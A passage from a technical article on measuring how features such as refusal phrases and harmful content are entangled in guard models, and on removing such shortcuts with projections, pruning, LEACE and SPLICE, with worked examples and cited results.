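Phi is −0.87 for GR-Train, so the association looks stronger there than in WildGuardMix, even though GR-Train has 114 counterexamples and WildGuardMix has none. This is because phi also depends on the number of harmless replies that are not refusals, which make up a larger share of WildGuardMix. Given its totals of refusals and harmful replies, WildGuardMix could not have a phi below −0.80. Adding 5,000 harmless non-refusals would move its phi to −0.56, even though every refusal would still be labelled unharmful.

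Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For two binary features, mutual information is a sum over the four combinations of their values. In WildGuardMix, knowing whether a reply is a refusal supplies 0.59 of the 0.97 bits needed to know its harm label. In GR-Train, it supplies 0.69 of 1.00 bits. Mutual information also works for features with many values, such as topic, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether features tend to occur together or exclude each other.

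GR-Train is the more skewed dataset by both summaries, but inserted refusals caused errors more often in the guard trained on WildGuardMix than in either guard trained on GR-Train. The guards also differ in design, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the conditional probability is more relevant to a suspected shortcut, because it describes what a guard learns to predict from a refusal.

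The choice of examples affects all of these numbers. The counts cover only harmful prompts. Including harmless prompts would probably add many harmless non-refusals, which would bring phi closer to zero. The GR-Train counts also leave out examples whose written reasoning contradicts the final label. Label counts also do not measure what a network learned from the labels.

### Latents that fire together

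The next level replaces human labels with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. One counts how often two latents are active on the same token. If A and B are the sets of tokens on which each latent fires, their Jaccard index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, one latent fires on 400 apologies, another fires on 100 refusals, and both fire on 80 tokens. The Jaccard index is 80 / 420, or 0.19, and phi is 0.39. If the latents were independent, they would share only about 4 tokens, so the Jaccard index makes a strong association look weak. It can also make unrelated latents look associated, because it doesn't account for chance overlap. Two independent latents that each fire on 80% of tokens have a Jaccard index of about 0.67.

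Phi corrects for chance, but both measures assume that each latent represents one feature. This assumption tends to fail when features are correlated, which is when measuring their co-occurrence matters most.

One cause of entanglement is hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few latents blends correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with two features at right angles and an autoencoder with a single latent. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the second was present in 20% of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first one's strength.

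Blending reduces the average error. Without the autoencoder's bias terms, a latent that points exactly along the first feature reconstructs it perfectly but misses the second. The second feature is present in 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting the latent toward the second feature causes a small error on the 20% of inputs that contain only the first, but reduces the large error on the 5% that contain both. The best mixture has 0.24 parts of the second feature for each part of the first, which lowers the average squared error to 0.038.

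When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a *negative* amount of the second one. A latent for refusal phrases in a guard could therefore include a negative amount of the harmful-content feature. If harmful content has no latent of its own, we cannot count how often the two fire together, and deleting the refusal latent would also alter the harm feature.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and his coauthors added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked whether the original latents moved along the directions of the new ones more than chance would explain. They tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. All of them showed hedging, and it was much worse in the narrower ones.

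A wider autoencoder is more prone to absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features, enough for one latent per feature. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned one latent that fired for the general feature except when the specific one was present, and another that fired for the specific feature and added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The reconstruction stayed perfect, and inputs with both features needed one active latent instead of two, which training rewards.

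This can reverse the sign of a measured association. The two features have a phi of +0.40 because the specific one never occurs without the general one. Their latents never fire together, so they have a Jaccard index of 0 and a phi of −0.11, which would wrongly suggest that the features exclude each other.

The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and carried some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Similarly, a "harmful request" latent might not fire on a particular kind of weapon because the latent for that weapon has absorbed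 part of the "harmful request" direction. Because hedging occurs in narrow autoencoders and absorption in wide ones, changing the width reduces one error but increases the other.

A related failure, also called absorption, merges several specific features into one general direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper code. Suppose k specific features are active at once, each consisting of a shared direction plus its own part of length α, and the autoencoder pays λ for every active latent. Using one latent per feature costs λk. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is at least as cheap when

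λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three active features, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 for separate latents and 1.25 for a shared direction. A family such as "weapons", "poisons" and "explosives" could therefore end up with only one latent, and it would then be impossible to count how often its members occur together. The formula matched direct comparisons of the loss to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, and trained autoencoders switched between separate and shared latents roughly where it predicted in 12 of 16 cases.

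Latents can also show how crowded a layer is. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 3.3 effective features. In a layer of two neurons, that is 1.65 features per neuron. A value above 1 suggests that some features have to share neurons but does not show which ones, so this measure cannot replace comparing two particular features.

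### Angles and distances

Geometric measures ask whether two features occupy the same part of activation space. For two feature directions u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 or −1 means they lie on the same line. In the earlier two-neuron example, the refusal direction (1, 0) and the harm direction (−0.5, 0.87) have a cosine of −0.5.

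Measured entanglement depends on how the feature directions are estimated. A common method subtracts the average activation of inputs without a feature from the average activation of inputs with it. When features are correlated, this can make them look entangled even if the network represents them separately. Suppose a layer represents refusal and harm as orthogonal unit vectors r and h, and its activations are the sum of the features present. In WildGuardMix, the average activation is r for refusals, because no refusal is harmful, and 0.78h for non-refusals. The estimated refusal direction is therefore r − 0.78h. The same method gives h − 0.82r for harm. The cosine between these estimates is −0.98, so the features look nearly opposite, although their true cosine is 0.

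Balanced comparisons avoid this problem. Comparing refusals with non-refusals among unharmful replies gives r, and comparing harmful with unharmful replies among non-refusals gives h. In real data, the groups will also differ in length and topic, which can distort the estimates in the same way.

A feature may need several directions, in which case one can compare subspaces. If the columns of U and V are k perpendicular unit vectors that span each feature's subspace, a simple measure of overlap is

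overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²F / k

where the F denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two planes that meet at a right angle along a line have an overlap of 0.5. This measure, too, needs a comparison with chance, since two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.2% for subspaces of 10 dimensions but 50% for subspaces of 2,048.

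A third approach compares groups of inputs without identifying any feature directions. Researchers developed it for unlearning, which means making a trained model lose chosen knowledge (the "forget" set) while keeping the rest (the "retain" set). *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) introduced an Entanglement Score for the two sets, now also called the Variance Entanglement Score. In outline, it is

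VES = spread within the two groups / separation between their means

A high score does not guarantee that the groups overlap, because two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the activations in one group are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and those in the other are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (0, −1). Both means are (0, 0), so the separation is zero and the score is infinite, although the groups share no points.

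Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects differences of this kind. It uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two points are close:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random points from one group, and y and y′ are random points from the other. A higher MMD² means the groups are further apart. With k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2), the four points above give an MMD² of 0.40, and identical groups would give 0.

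Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used both measures to compare biology articles with other Wikipedia articles in six language models. They found that unlearning did less collateral damage in the less entangled models. They warn that values are not comparable between pairs of topics, so they report only each pair's change relative to a baseline model. A single score therefore cannot show that refusals and harmful replies are "highly entangled". The measures also reflect every difference between two groups of texts, so if refusals are shorter than harmful replies, the difference in length affects the score.

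### Overlapping weights

Pruning acts on weights, so it seems natural to ask whether two behaviours need the same ones. One can score every weight for each behaviour, for instance with SNIP, keep the highest-scoring weights for each as the sets S₁ and S₂, and compute their Jaccard index:

J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Suppose a layer has a million weights, and each behaviour's set contains the top 1%, or 10,000. If the sets share 500 weights, the Jaccard index is 500 / 19,500, or 0.026. Random sets of this size would share about 100 weights and have an index of 0.005, so even this small index reflects five times the overlap expected by chance. If each set instead contained the top half of the weights, chance would give an index of about 0.33, so a Jaccard index should be reported with the set sizes.

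The overlap also depends on the examples used for scoring. If both behaviours are scored on chatbot conversations, both sets will include weights that handle the format of a conversation. This raises the overlap even if the behaviours have little in common. Wei and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by excluding weights that also scored high on general tasks.

Low overlap in weights does not show that two behaviours are independent. A chatbot might detect a harmful request in its early layers and produce a refusal in its later ones. The two sets of weights could be separate, yet pruning the early weights would stop the refusals, because the later layers would no longer receive the signal that triggers a refusal.

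### Removing one feature and testing the other

The most direct test of entanglement is to ablate one feature, meaning to remove its contribution, and see how well the network still handles the other. For features A and B, one can compute

D(B → A) = error on A after ablating B − error on A before

D(A → B) = error on B after ablating A − error on B before

The two numbers can differ. In the chatbot just described, ablating the recognition of harmful requests would stop the refusals, while ablating the refusals might leave recognition intact. Similarly, when Orgad and colleagues pruned models' ability to write harmful responses, the models could still recognise harmful requests. We can't tell from that result how removing recognition would affect the writing ability. An engineer who plans to delete a shortcut mainly needs to know how deleting it would affect the safety-relevant feature, but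 measuring the reverse effect helps to show whether the two share a mechanism or one merely depends on the other.

The result also depends on how one does the ablation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, and placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. Removing B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Retraining only the part of the network that reads out the features, so that it stopped reporting B, left the error on A at 0.020. After either edit, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance. By the first test the features are entangled, and by the second they are not. (The published comparison removes B and measures A, but not the reverse.)

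So a causal measurement should use the kind of edit the engineer plans to make. It should also include a check that the ablation worked, because an edit that barely changes B will leave A unharmed whether or not they are entangled.

### Co-occurrence is not entanglement

In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders, features A and B occurred independently, so they appeared together as often as expected by chance. They were entangled because the researchers had put them on the same axis. Conversely, features that often occur together can be stored separately.

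Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on features that came in correlated groups. One model had to fit two groups of ten features into ten dimensions. Features within each group were nearly at right angles, so most of the overlap was between groups. This makes sense because overlapping features interfere when they are active together, which happens less often for features from different groups.

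When there were too few dimensions for right angles, as with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the models instead placed the members of each pair side by side, and sometimes a correlated group collapsed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that this overlap can help when two features usually occur together. The presence of one then often means the other is present too, so the interference between them reinforces the signal.

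According to the paper, this works less well on new inputs whose correlations differ from those in training, which is what happens when a spurious correlation breaks. Suppose the directions of a background feature and an object feature have a cosine similarity of 0.8. On an image with the background but no object, a simple readout along the object's direction gives 0.8 instead of 0.

Features that rarely co-occur can share an axis with less error if they have opposite signs. For example, feature A can be at +1 and feature B at −1 on one axis, with each readout setting negative values to zero. When only one feature is present, its readout gives 1 and the other gives 0, which is correct. When both are present at full strength, they cancel and both readouts give 0. Errors occur only on inputs with both features, so the average error shrinks as such inputs become rarer.

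Samanta and colleagues tested how often networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained 1,200 small autoencoders with four hidden sizes and six levels of feature sparsity. Whenever A and B were both present in an input, a "gate" removed one of them with a set probability. They counted a pair as opposite if the cosine was below −0.9:

| Probability that the gate removes one feature | Runs with an opposite pair | Share |
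|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 of 240 | 5.4% |
| 25% | 61 of 240 | 25.4% |
| 50% | 76 of 240 | 31.7% |
| 75% | 89 of 240 | 37.1% |
| 100% | 116 of 240 | 48.3% |

The increase is large, but the gate changed more than co-occurrence. Removing a feature also makes that feature rarer overall, and rarity by itself can encourage features to share directions. If each feature is present with probability p before the gate, and the gate acts with probability g, the final frequency of each feature is

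p − gp² / 2

A gate that always acts reduces each feature's frequency from 50% to 37.5% at p = 0.5, but only from 1% to 0.995% at p = 0.01. The confound therefore goes from serious to trivial as the features become rarer. The pooled table cannot separate the common-feature and rare-feature cases, and a cleaner test would hold the frequencies fixed.

Together with the toy results of Elhage and colleagues, this gives examples of all four combinations:

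| | Separate directions | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Often together** | Ten correlated features at nearly right angles | Correlated pairs side by side in two dimensions |
| **Rarely together** | Any two features in a layer with a dimension for each | Two features on opposite ends of one axis |

Label counts measure how often two features co-occur in a dataset, not whether a network has entangled them. The distinction also matters for repair, because adding counterexamples to the dataset changes how often the features co-occur but does not necessarily change their entanglement in a network that is already trained.

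*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because of a real relationship in the data. One way to tell them apart is to train several networks and compare the cosines between their feature directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes this comparison for small models trained from ten random starting points in each condition. For six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two models' cosines was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when features were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when all of them were correlated. Without correlations, which features overlapped depended largely on chance. In that case, a cosine measured in one network may be a poor guide to another network trained on the same data.

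In WildGuardMix, no refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled harmful. The toy models do not establish that this pattern would give a guard opposite directions for refusal and harm. Guards start out as language models that have already learned features from other text, and Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal in language models.

### Which measure to use

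The choice depends on the decision that an engineer has to make:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Could the training data have taught this shortcut? | Conditional probability of the label given the cue, with all four counts |
| Do the two features appear in the same inputs, when nobody has labelled them? | Phi between latents, checked on a labelled sample |
| Would deleting one direction damage the other feature? | Cosine or subspace overlap, with directions estimated from balanced groups |
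| Did a change in training pull two kinds of text apart? | VES and MMD, relative to a baseline model |
| Would pruning for one behaviour hit weights that the other uses? | Jaccard overlap of the weight sets, compared with chance |
| Does this particular edit damage the feature to be kept? | Ablation, with both features tested afterwards |

Selective removal is defined by how much the retained feature's effect changes, and only ablation measures that change. The other measures take less compute and can help an engineer choose a target or a method, but the engineer would still need to make the edit and test the retained feature before calling the removal selective.

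## Why shared directions limit removal

For linear edits, we can use geometry to predict much of the damage to a safety-relevant feature before making the edit, whereas ablation measures it afterward. The damage depends on the cosine between the spurious and safety-relevant feature directions, and on whether the edit can mix neurons or can only delete them, as pruning does.

### Orthogonal and oblique projections

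Let u be the direction of the feature to retain and v the direction of the target. Both have length 1, and their cosine is ρ = u · v. The simplest way to remove v is an orthogonal projection, which subtracts from each activation vector x its component along v:

Px = x − (v · x)v

This sends v to zero and u to u − ρv, which has the squared length

‖u − ρv‖² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

A later layer that still reads along u also gets 1 − ρ² instead of 1. In the guard example with three features on two neurons, refusal phrases had the direction (1, 0) and harmful instructions (−0.5, 0.87), so ρ was −0.5. Deleting the first neuron was an orthogonal projection, so the reading for harmful instructions fell to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

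An oblique projection can remove v and leave u intact. In the plane that contains both directions, it is

Px = u · [(u − ρv) · x] / (1 − ρ²)

Setting x = v gives zero, and setting x = u gives u. Anything perpendicular to the plane can stay as it is.

The drawback is that P amplifies some vectors, making them longer. To see why, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. P removes v and preserves u, so applying it to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. Ps therefore has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). Samanta and colleagues use this argument to prove that every linear map that removes v and preserves u amplifies some vector by at least this factor. The projection above achieves this minimum.

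| Cosine ρ | Squared length left by orthogonal removal | Least amplification that keeps u intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0 | No such linear map |

At |ρ| = 1, u is either v or −v, so any linear map that sends v to zero also sends u to zero.

Selective removal allows some error, and Samanta and colleagues also give an approximate version of the bound. Suppose an edit moves u by a distance of at most d, leaves v with a length of at most r, and amplifies nothing by more than K. Then

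d + |ρ|r ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

An edit that removes 75% of the target's length (r = 0.25) without any amplification (K = 1) must move the retained direction by at least 0.45 when ρ = 0.95 and by at least 0.20 when ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.3, the bound sets no minimum. Allowing twofold amplification (K = 2) lowers the minimum at ρ = 0.95 to 0.14.

Most pairs of features in a large layer are probably far from these extremes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one reduces the other's squared length by about 0.02%. The bound matters for pairs that training has placed close together, such as the correlated pairs in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Small overlaps also add up when an edit removes many directions. Deleting half of a layer's dimensions removes half of a random direction's squared length on average.

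### What amplification costs

Amplification is harmful only because real layers contain noise and other features besides u and v. Suppose every direction has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a later neuron activates when its reading of the retained feature exceeds 0.5. With the layer intact, the neuron wrongly activates on 0.6% of inputs that lack the feature. After an oblique projection, this error rate is 0.9% at ρ = 0.3, 7% at ρ = 0.8 and 22% at ρ = 0.95.

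Orthogonal removal shrinks the retained feature instead of amplifying the noise as oblique removal does, but a readout that scales the feature back up also scales up the noise, so the error rates are the same. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions after a linear readout is refitted without a penalty on large weights. An oblique projection therefore helps mainly when the later layers stay frozen. It also helps when noise enters after the edit, for example through rounding, because it keeps the feature at full length.

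Other features can suffer more than the noise calculation suggests. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, normally keeps small amounts of interference from reaching the output, as Bereska and colleagues explain, but amplification can make them large. Suppose a third feature has a cosine of 0.1 with u and −0.1 with v, and ρ is 0.95. Before the edit, the third feature on its own gives a reading of 0.1 along u, which a slightly negative bias would silence. After the oblique projection, the reading is

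(0.1 + 0.95 · 0.1) / (1 − 0.95²) = 2.0

which is twice the reading that the retained feature itself produces.

The guard example has a milder version of this problem. An oblique projection that removes refusal phrases restores the reading for harmful instructions to 1 but lowers the reading for medical vocabulary to 0.5. Deleting the neuron leaves both at 0.75.

Removal also has a benefit in that example, because the cosine between the two directions is negative. In the intact layer, adding a refusal phrase to harmful instructions lowers their reading from 1 to 0.5. Deleting the neuron raises that reading to 0.75, and the oblique projection raises it to 1. An engineer who tests only ordinary harmful replies would see the loss from deletion but not this gain.

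### Pruning can only delete

A projection can combine neurons, but pruning can't. Suppose a different layer represents harmful content as (0.8, 0.6) and refusal phrases as (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so an orthogonal projection removes refusal phrases at no cost to harmful content. It computes new activations from the old ones:

new neuron 1 = 0.64 · neuron 1 + 0.48 · neuron 2

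new neuron 2 = 0.48 · neuron 1 + 0.36 · neuron 2

Structured pruning can only delete one neuron or the other, and either deletion damages both features. The last column of the table gives the reading for harmful content when the input contains only a refusal phrase.

| Edit | Harmful content | Refusal phrase | False harm reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Projection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete neuron 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
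| Delete neuron 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Either deletion also puts both features on a single axis, so the cosine between them changes from 0 to −1 or 1. After that, no linear edit to this layer can separate them.

Deleting individual weights gives the engineer more options, but it can still fail to remove a shortcut. Suppose the harm verdict is a weighted sum of the two neurons, with weights (0.2, 1.4). Harmful content then raises the verdict by 1, and a refusal phrase lowers it by 1, which is the shortcut the engineer wants to remove. The ideal weights are (0.8, 0.6), which respond to harmful content and ignore the phrase. Reaching them requires quadrupling the first weight and more than halving the second, but pruning can only set weights to zero. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight, 0.2. Harmful content would then raise the verdict by only 0.84, while the phrase would lower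 it by 1.12, so the guard would rely on the phrase more than before.

A neuron in a real network has thousands of input weights, and deleting some set of them may come close to removing only the neuron's response to the target feature. That set would have to account for nearly all of the response to the target and hardly any of the response to the retained feature. Each additional feature the engineer wants to protect adds another condition.

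An engineer can instead fold a projection into the next layer's weight matrix W, so that the network needs no extra step when it runs:

W′ = WP = W − (Wv)vᵀ

Folding a projection into the weights changes the weight from neuron j to output i whenever output i responds to the target direction and neuron j carries part of it. If the target is spread over a layer of 4,096 neurons, this could alter most of the 16.8 million weights in a square matrix. Few of them become zero, so this isn't pruning and saves no memory.

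If the weights are already quantized to a 4-bit grid, rounding them to the same grid after this edit undoes every change smaller than half a step. The engineer should therefore apply the projection to the weights before quantizing them.

An engineer can turn a projection into a deletion by first rotating the layer's coordinates so that the target feature's direction lies along a single neuron. The result matches the projection only if no nonlinear function acts on individual neurons between the two weight matrices. Removing one feature this way also saves very little, because it narrows the layer by only one neuron.

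### What LEACE guarantees

The derivations so far assume that the engineer knows both directions, but usually they have only labelled examples. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives the linear edit that removes a labelled concept from such examples while changing the activations as little as possible.

Their criterion, linear guardedness, holds when no linear predictor can use the activations to predict the label better than a predictor that always gives the same answer, for any convex loss (a class that includes the standard training losses). They prove that this is true exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as badly on the individual activations as it would if each were replaced by the average for its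 label. If those averages are equal, the replacement gives the predictor the same input every time, so it can't do better than a constant answer.

For a yes-or-no label, let c be the vector of covariances between the label and each neuron. A linear map P achieves guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. Many maps satisfy this, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

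Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula usually gives an oblique projection.

An example with two features shows the role of Σ. The features vary independently, each with variance 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.8. If the layer contains nothing else, LEACE removes the target and leaves the other feature intact, even though the formula contains no label for that feature. Adding noise with variance 0.36 in every direction lowers the retained feature's reading to 0.68, halfway between the 1 given by the exact oblique projection and the 0.36 given by orthogonal removal. With more noise, LEACE moves closer to orthogonal removal, because the oblique projection would amplify the noise, which would change the activations more than damaging the feature does.

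Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that uses orthogonal projection. They removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They conclude that SAL does more collateral damage, which is plausible because both methods remove the same linear information. The experiment does not show how much collateral damage LEACE did, because models need part-of-speech information to predict text, and losing it would raise the error anyway.

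One limit of LEACE's guarantee is that it covers only linear predictors. If a feature appears as +1 or −1 equally often and as 0 when absent, its average is zero whether or not it is present. LEACE therefore leaves it unchanged, and a nonlinear predictor can still detect it from the absolute value.

It also applies only to the examples used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully fitted linear probe must score at chance on those examples, so testing on them provides no evidence about new data. A small difference between the averages can remain there. Its expected squared size is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so using four times as many examples would roughly halve the difference.

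Finally, LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, which doesn't protect any particular feature. If the retained feature is correlated with the target, c includes part of the retained feature's direction, and LEACE removes that part too. Holsteg and colleagues tested this on short biographies, where they removed gender and tried to keep information about whether the person was a professor. When the two labels matched in 90% of the biographies, LEACE left 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the profession, and SAL left 0.1%.

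SPLICE also requires that the covariance with a chosen label stay the same. This is possible unless the covariance vectors for the two labels are parallel after a rescaling that gives every direction equal variance. That case is the statistical counterpart of |ρ| = 1.

SPLICE was applied to the last layer of Llama models, without retraining, to remove their use of stereotypes, such as expecting a plumber to be "he", while keeping factual gender information, as in "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplied the model's odds of choosing "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

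| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and the orthogonal method did the most damage to factual gender. SPLICE kept the factual effect strong in both models but changed its size. If a selective edit could allow only a small change in either direction, neither model's result would qualify. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and note that it prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small.

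Another of their experiments involved a safety-relevant feature, toxicity, in user comments in English, German and French. They removed information about each comment's language, kept information about whether it was toxic, and then refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights. When language and toxicity were strongly linked in the training data, SPLICE gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL. None of their experiments involved compression.

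### Editing the layer or the output

The small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues are the extreme case because they represent features A and B in opposite directions (ρ = −1).

In 30 of these networks, the researchers compared edits to the four-dimensional layer with edits to B's output. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it (0.5 is chance).

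| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Scale B's output to 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

After either edit to the layer to remove the shared direction, the output for A was no more accurate than a constant zero. A is present in only 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, so even a constant zero would have an expected error of only about 0.041.

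Removing B's direction added a total of about 0.072 to the errors of the 15 other features, and A accounted for only 0.025 of this. The remaining two thirds came from the other 14 features, which nobody had paired with B but which shared the same four dimensions.

LEACE could not do better at this cosine. B occurs independently of the other features, so its covariance with the layer points along B's direction, and any edit that satisfies the guardedness condition must delete that direction. Samanta and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the LEACE theorem, which does not guarantee that A is preserved.

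Training B's output to stay low did not change the error on A at all, but the experiment's design guaranteed this. Each output has its own weights and bias, and the researchers kept the rest of the network fixed, so penalizing B's output could change only B's own parameters. The four-dimensional layer still contained B, which the researchers could partly recover. Output suppression therefore stops an output from using a feature but leaves the feature in the network, which is what a guard needs for refusal phrases.

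Shrinking B's output to 1/17 of its size did not affect detection, because dividing every score by the same number keeps the scores in the same order.

### Nonlinear edits and other layers

The formulas based on ρ, including the impossibility at |ρ| = 1, apply only to linear edits of a single layer. Nonlinear edits can do better when two features point in opposite directions. Suppose feature A points toward +1 and feature B toward −1 on the same axis. Setting negative values to zero removes B from inputs that contain only B and leaves inputs that contain only A unchanged. If both features point toward +1, this fails because A at strength 0.5 gives the same value as B at strength 0.5. The linear bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on the size of ρ, not its sign.

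Some errors remain even when two features, A and B, have opposite directions. In the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, an input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same activations as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features are equal. No edit to that layer, linear or not, can give the correct value of A for both inputs. The size of this problem depends on how often the features occur together, and in these autoencoders they did so in about 1% of inputs.

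Extra dimensions help only with a nonlinear function, because a linear map keeps opposite directions opposite. With ReLU, one neuron can carry the positive half of the axis and another the negative half, so A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). Deleting the second neuron then removes B without affecting inputs that contain only A. No linear edit one layer earlier could do this, so an engineer should measure the cosine between A and B in several layers before choosing where to edit.

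Removing a feature from one layer doesn't always remove it from the network, because many networks have connections that skip layers and can carry a second copy of the feature past the edit. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to every layer of their language models. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer.

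Retraining the later layers can also undo part of an edit. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and predicted people's professions from their biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction.

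## What correlation in the data makes impossible

Storing two features at right angles avoids the projection problems described in the last section, but correlations in the data can still limit how cleanly one feature can be removed. Features that usually occur together carry information about each other, so completely hiding one also hides part of the other.

### A ceiling on what survives

Suppose an engineer edits a network until its representation Z is statistically independent of the spurious feature S, so that no predictor can use Z to guess S. How much information about the safety-relevant feature R can Z still contain?

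Entropy, written H(R), measures uncertainty about R in bits, and a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. H(R|S) is the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known. If Z is independent of S, then

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; R, S) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; R|S) = I(Z; R|S) ≤ H(R|S)

The first step holds because Z contains at least as much information about R and S together as about R alone. The next step splits that information into a part about S and a part about R once S is known. The first part is zero because Z and S are independent, and the second cannot exceed the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known.

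Suppose a guard model checks replies, half of which are harmful (R = 1) and half of which contain no refusal phrase (S = 1). If R and S agree on 90% of replies, H(R|S) is 0.47 bits, so an edit that removes all information about S can keep at most 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether a reply is harmful. If they agree on 60%, the edit can keep up to 0.97 bits.

### A floor on errors

Information measured in bits is hard to translate into missed detections. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a bound on errors instead, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They were studying fairness, so S was a person's group, such as gender, and they did not compress any models.

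Call the share of harmful replies in each group its base rate, b₀ for replies with a refusal phrase and b₁ for replies without one. If Z is independent of S, a classifier that uses only Z must flag the same share q of both groups. A classifier that flags a share q of a group with base rate b gets at least |b − q| of that group wrong. Adding the two groups gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − q| + |b₁ − q| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

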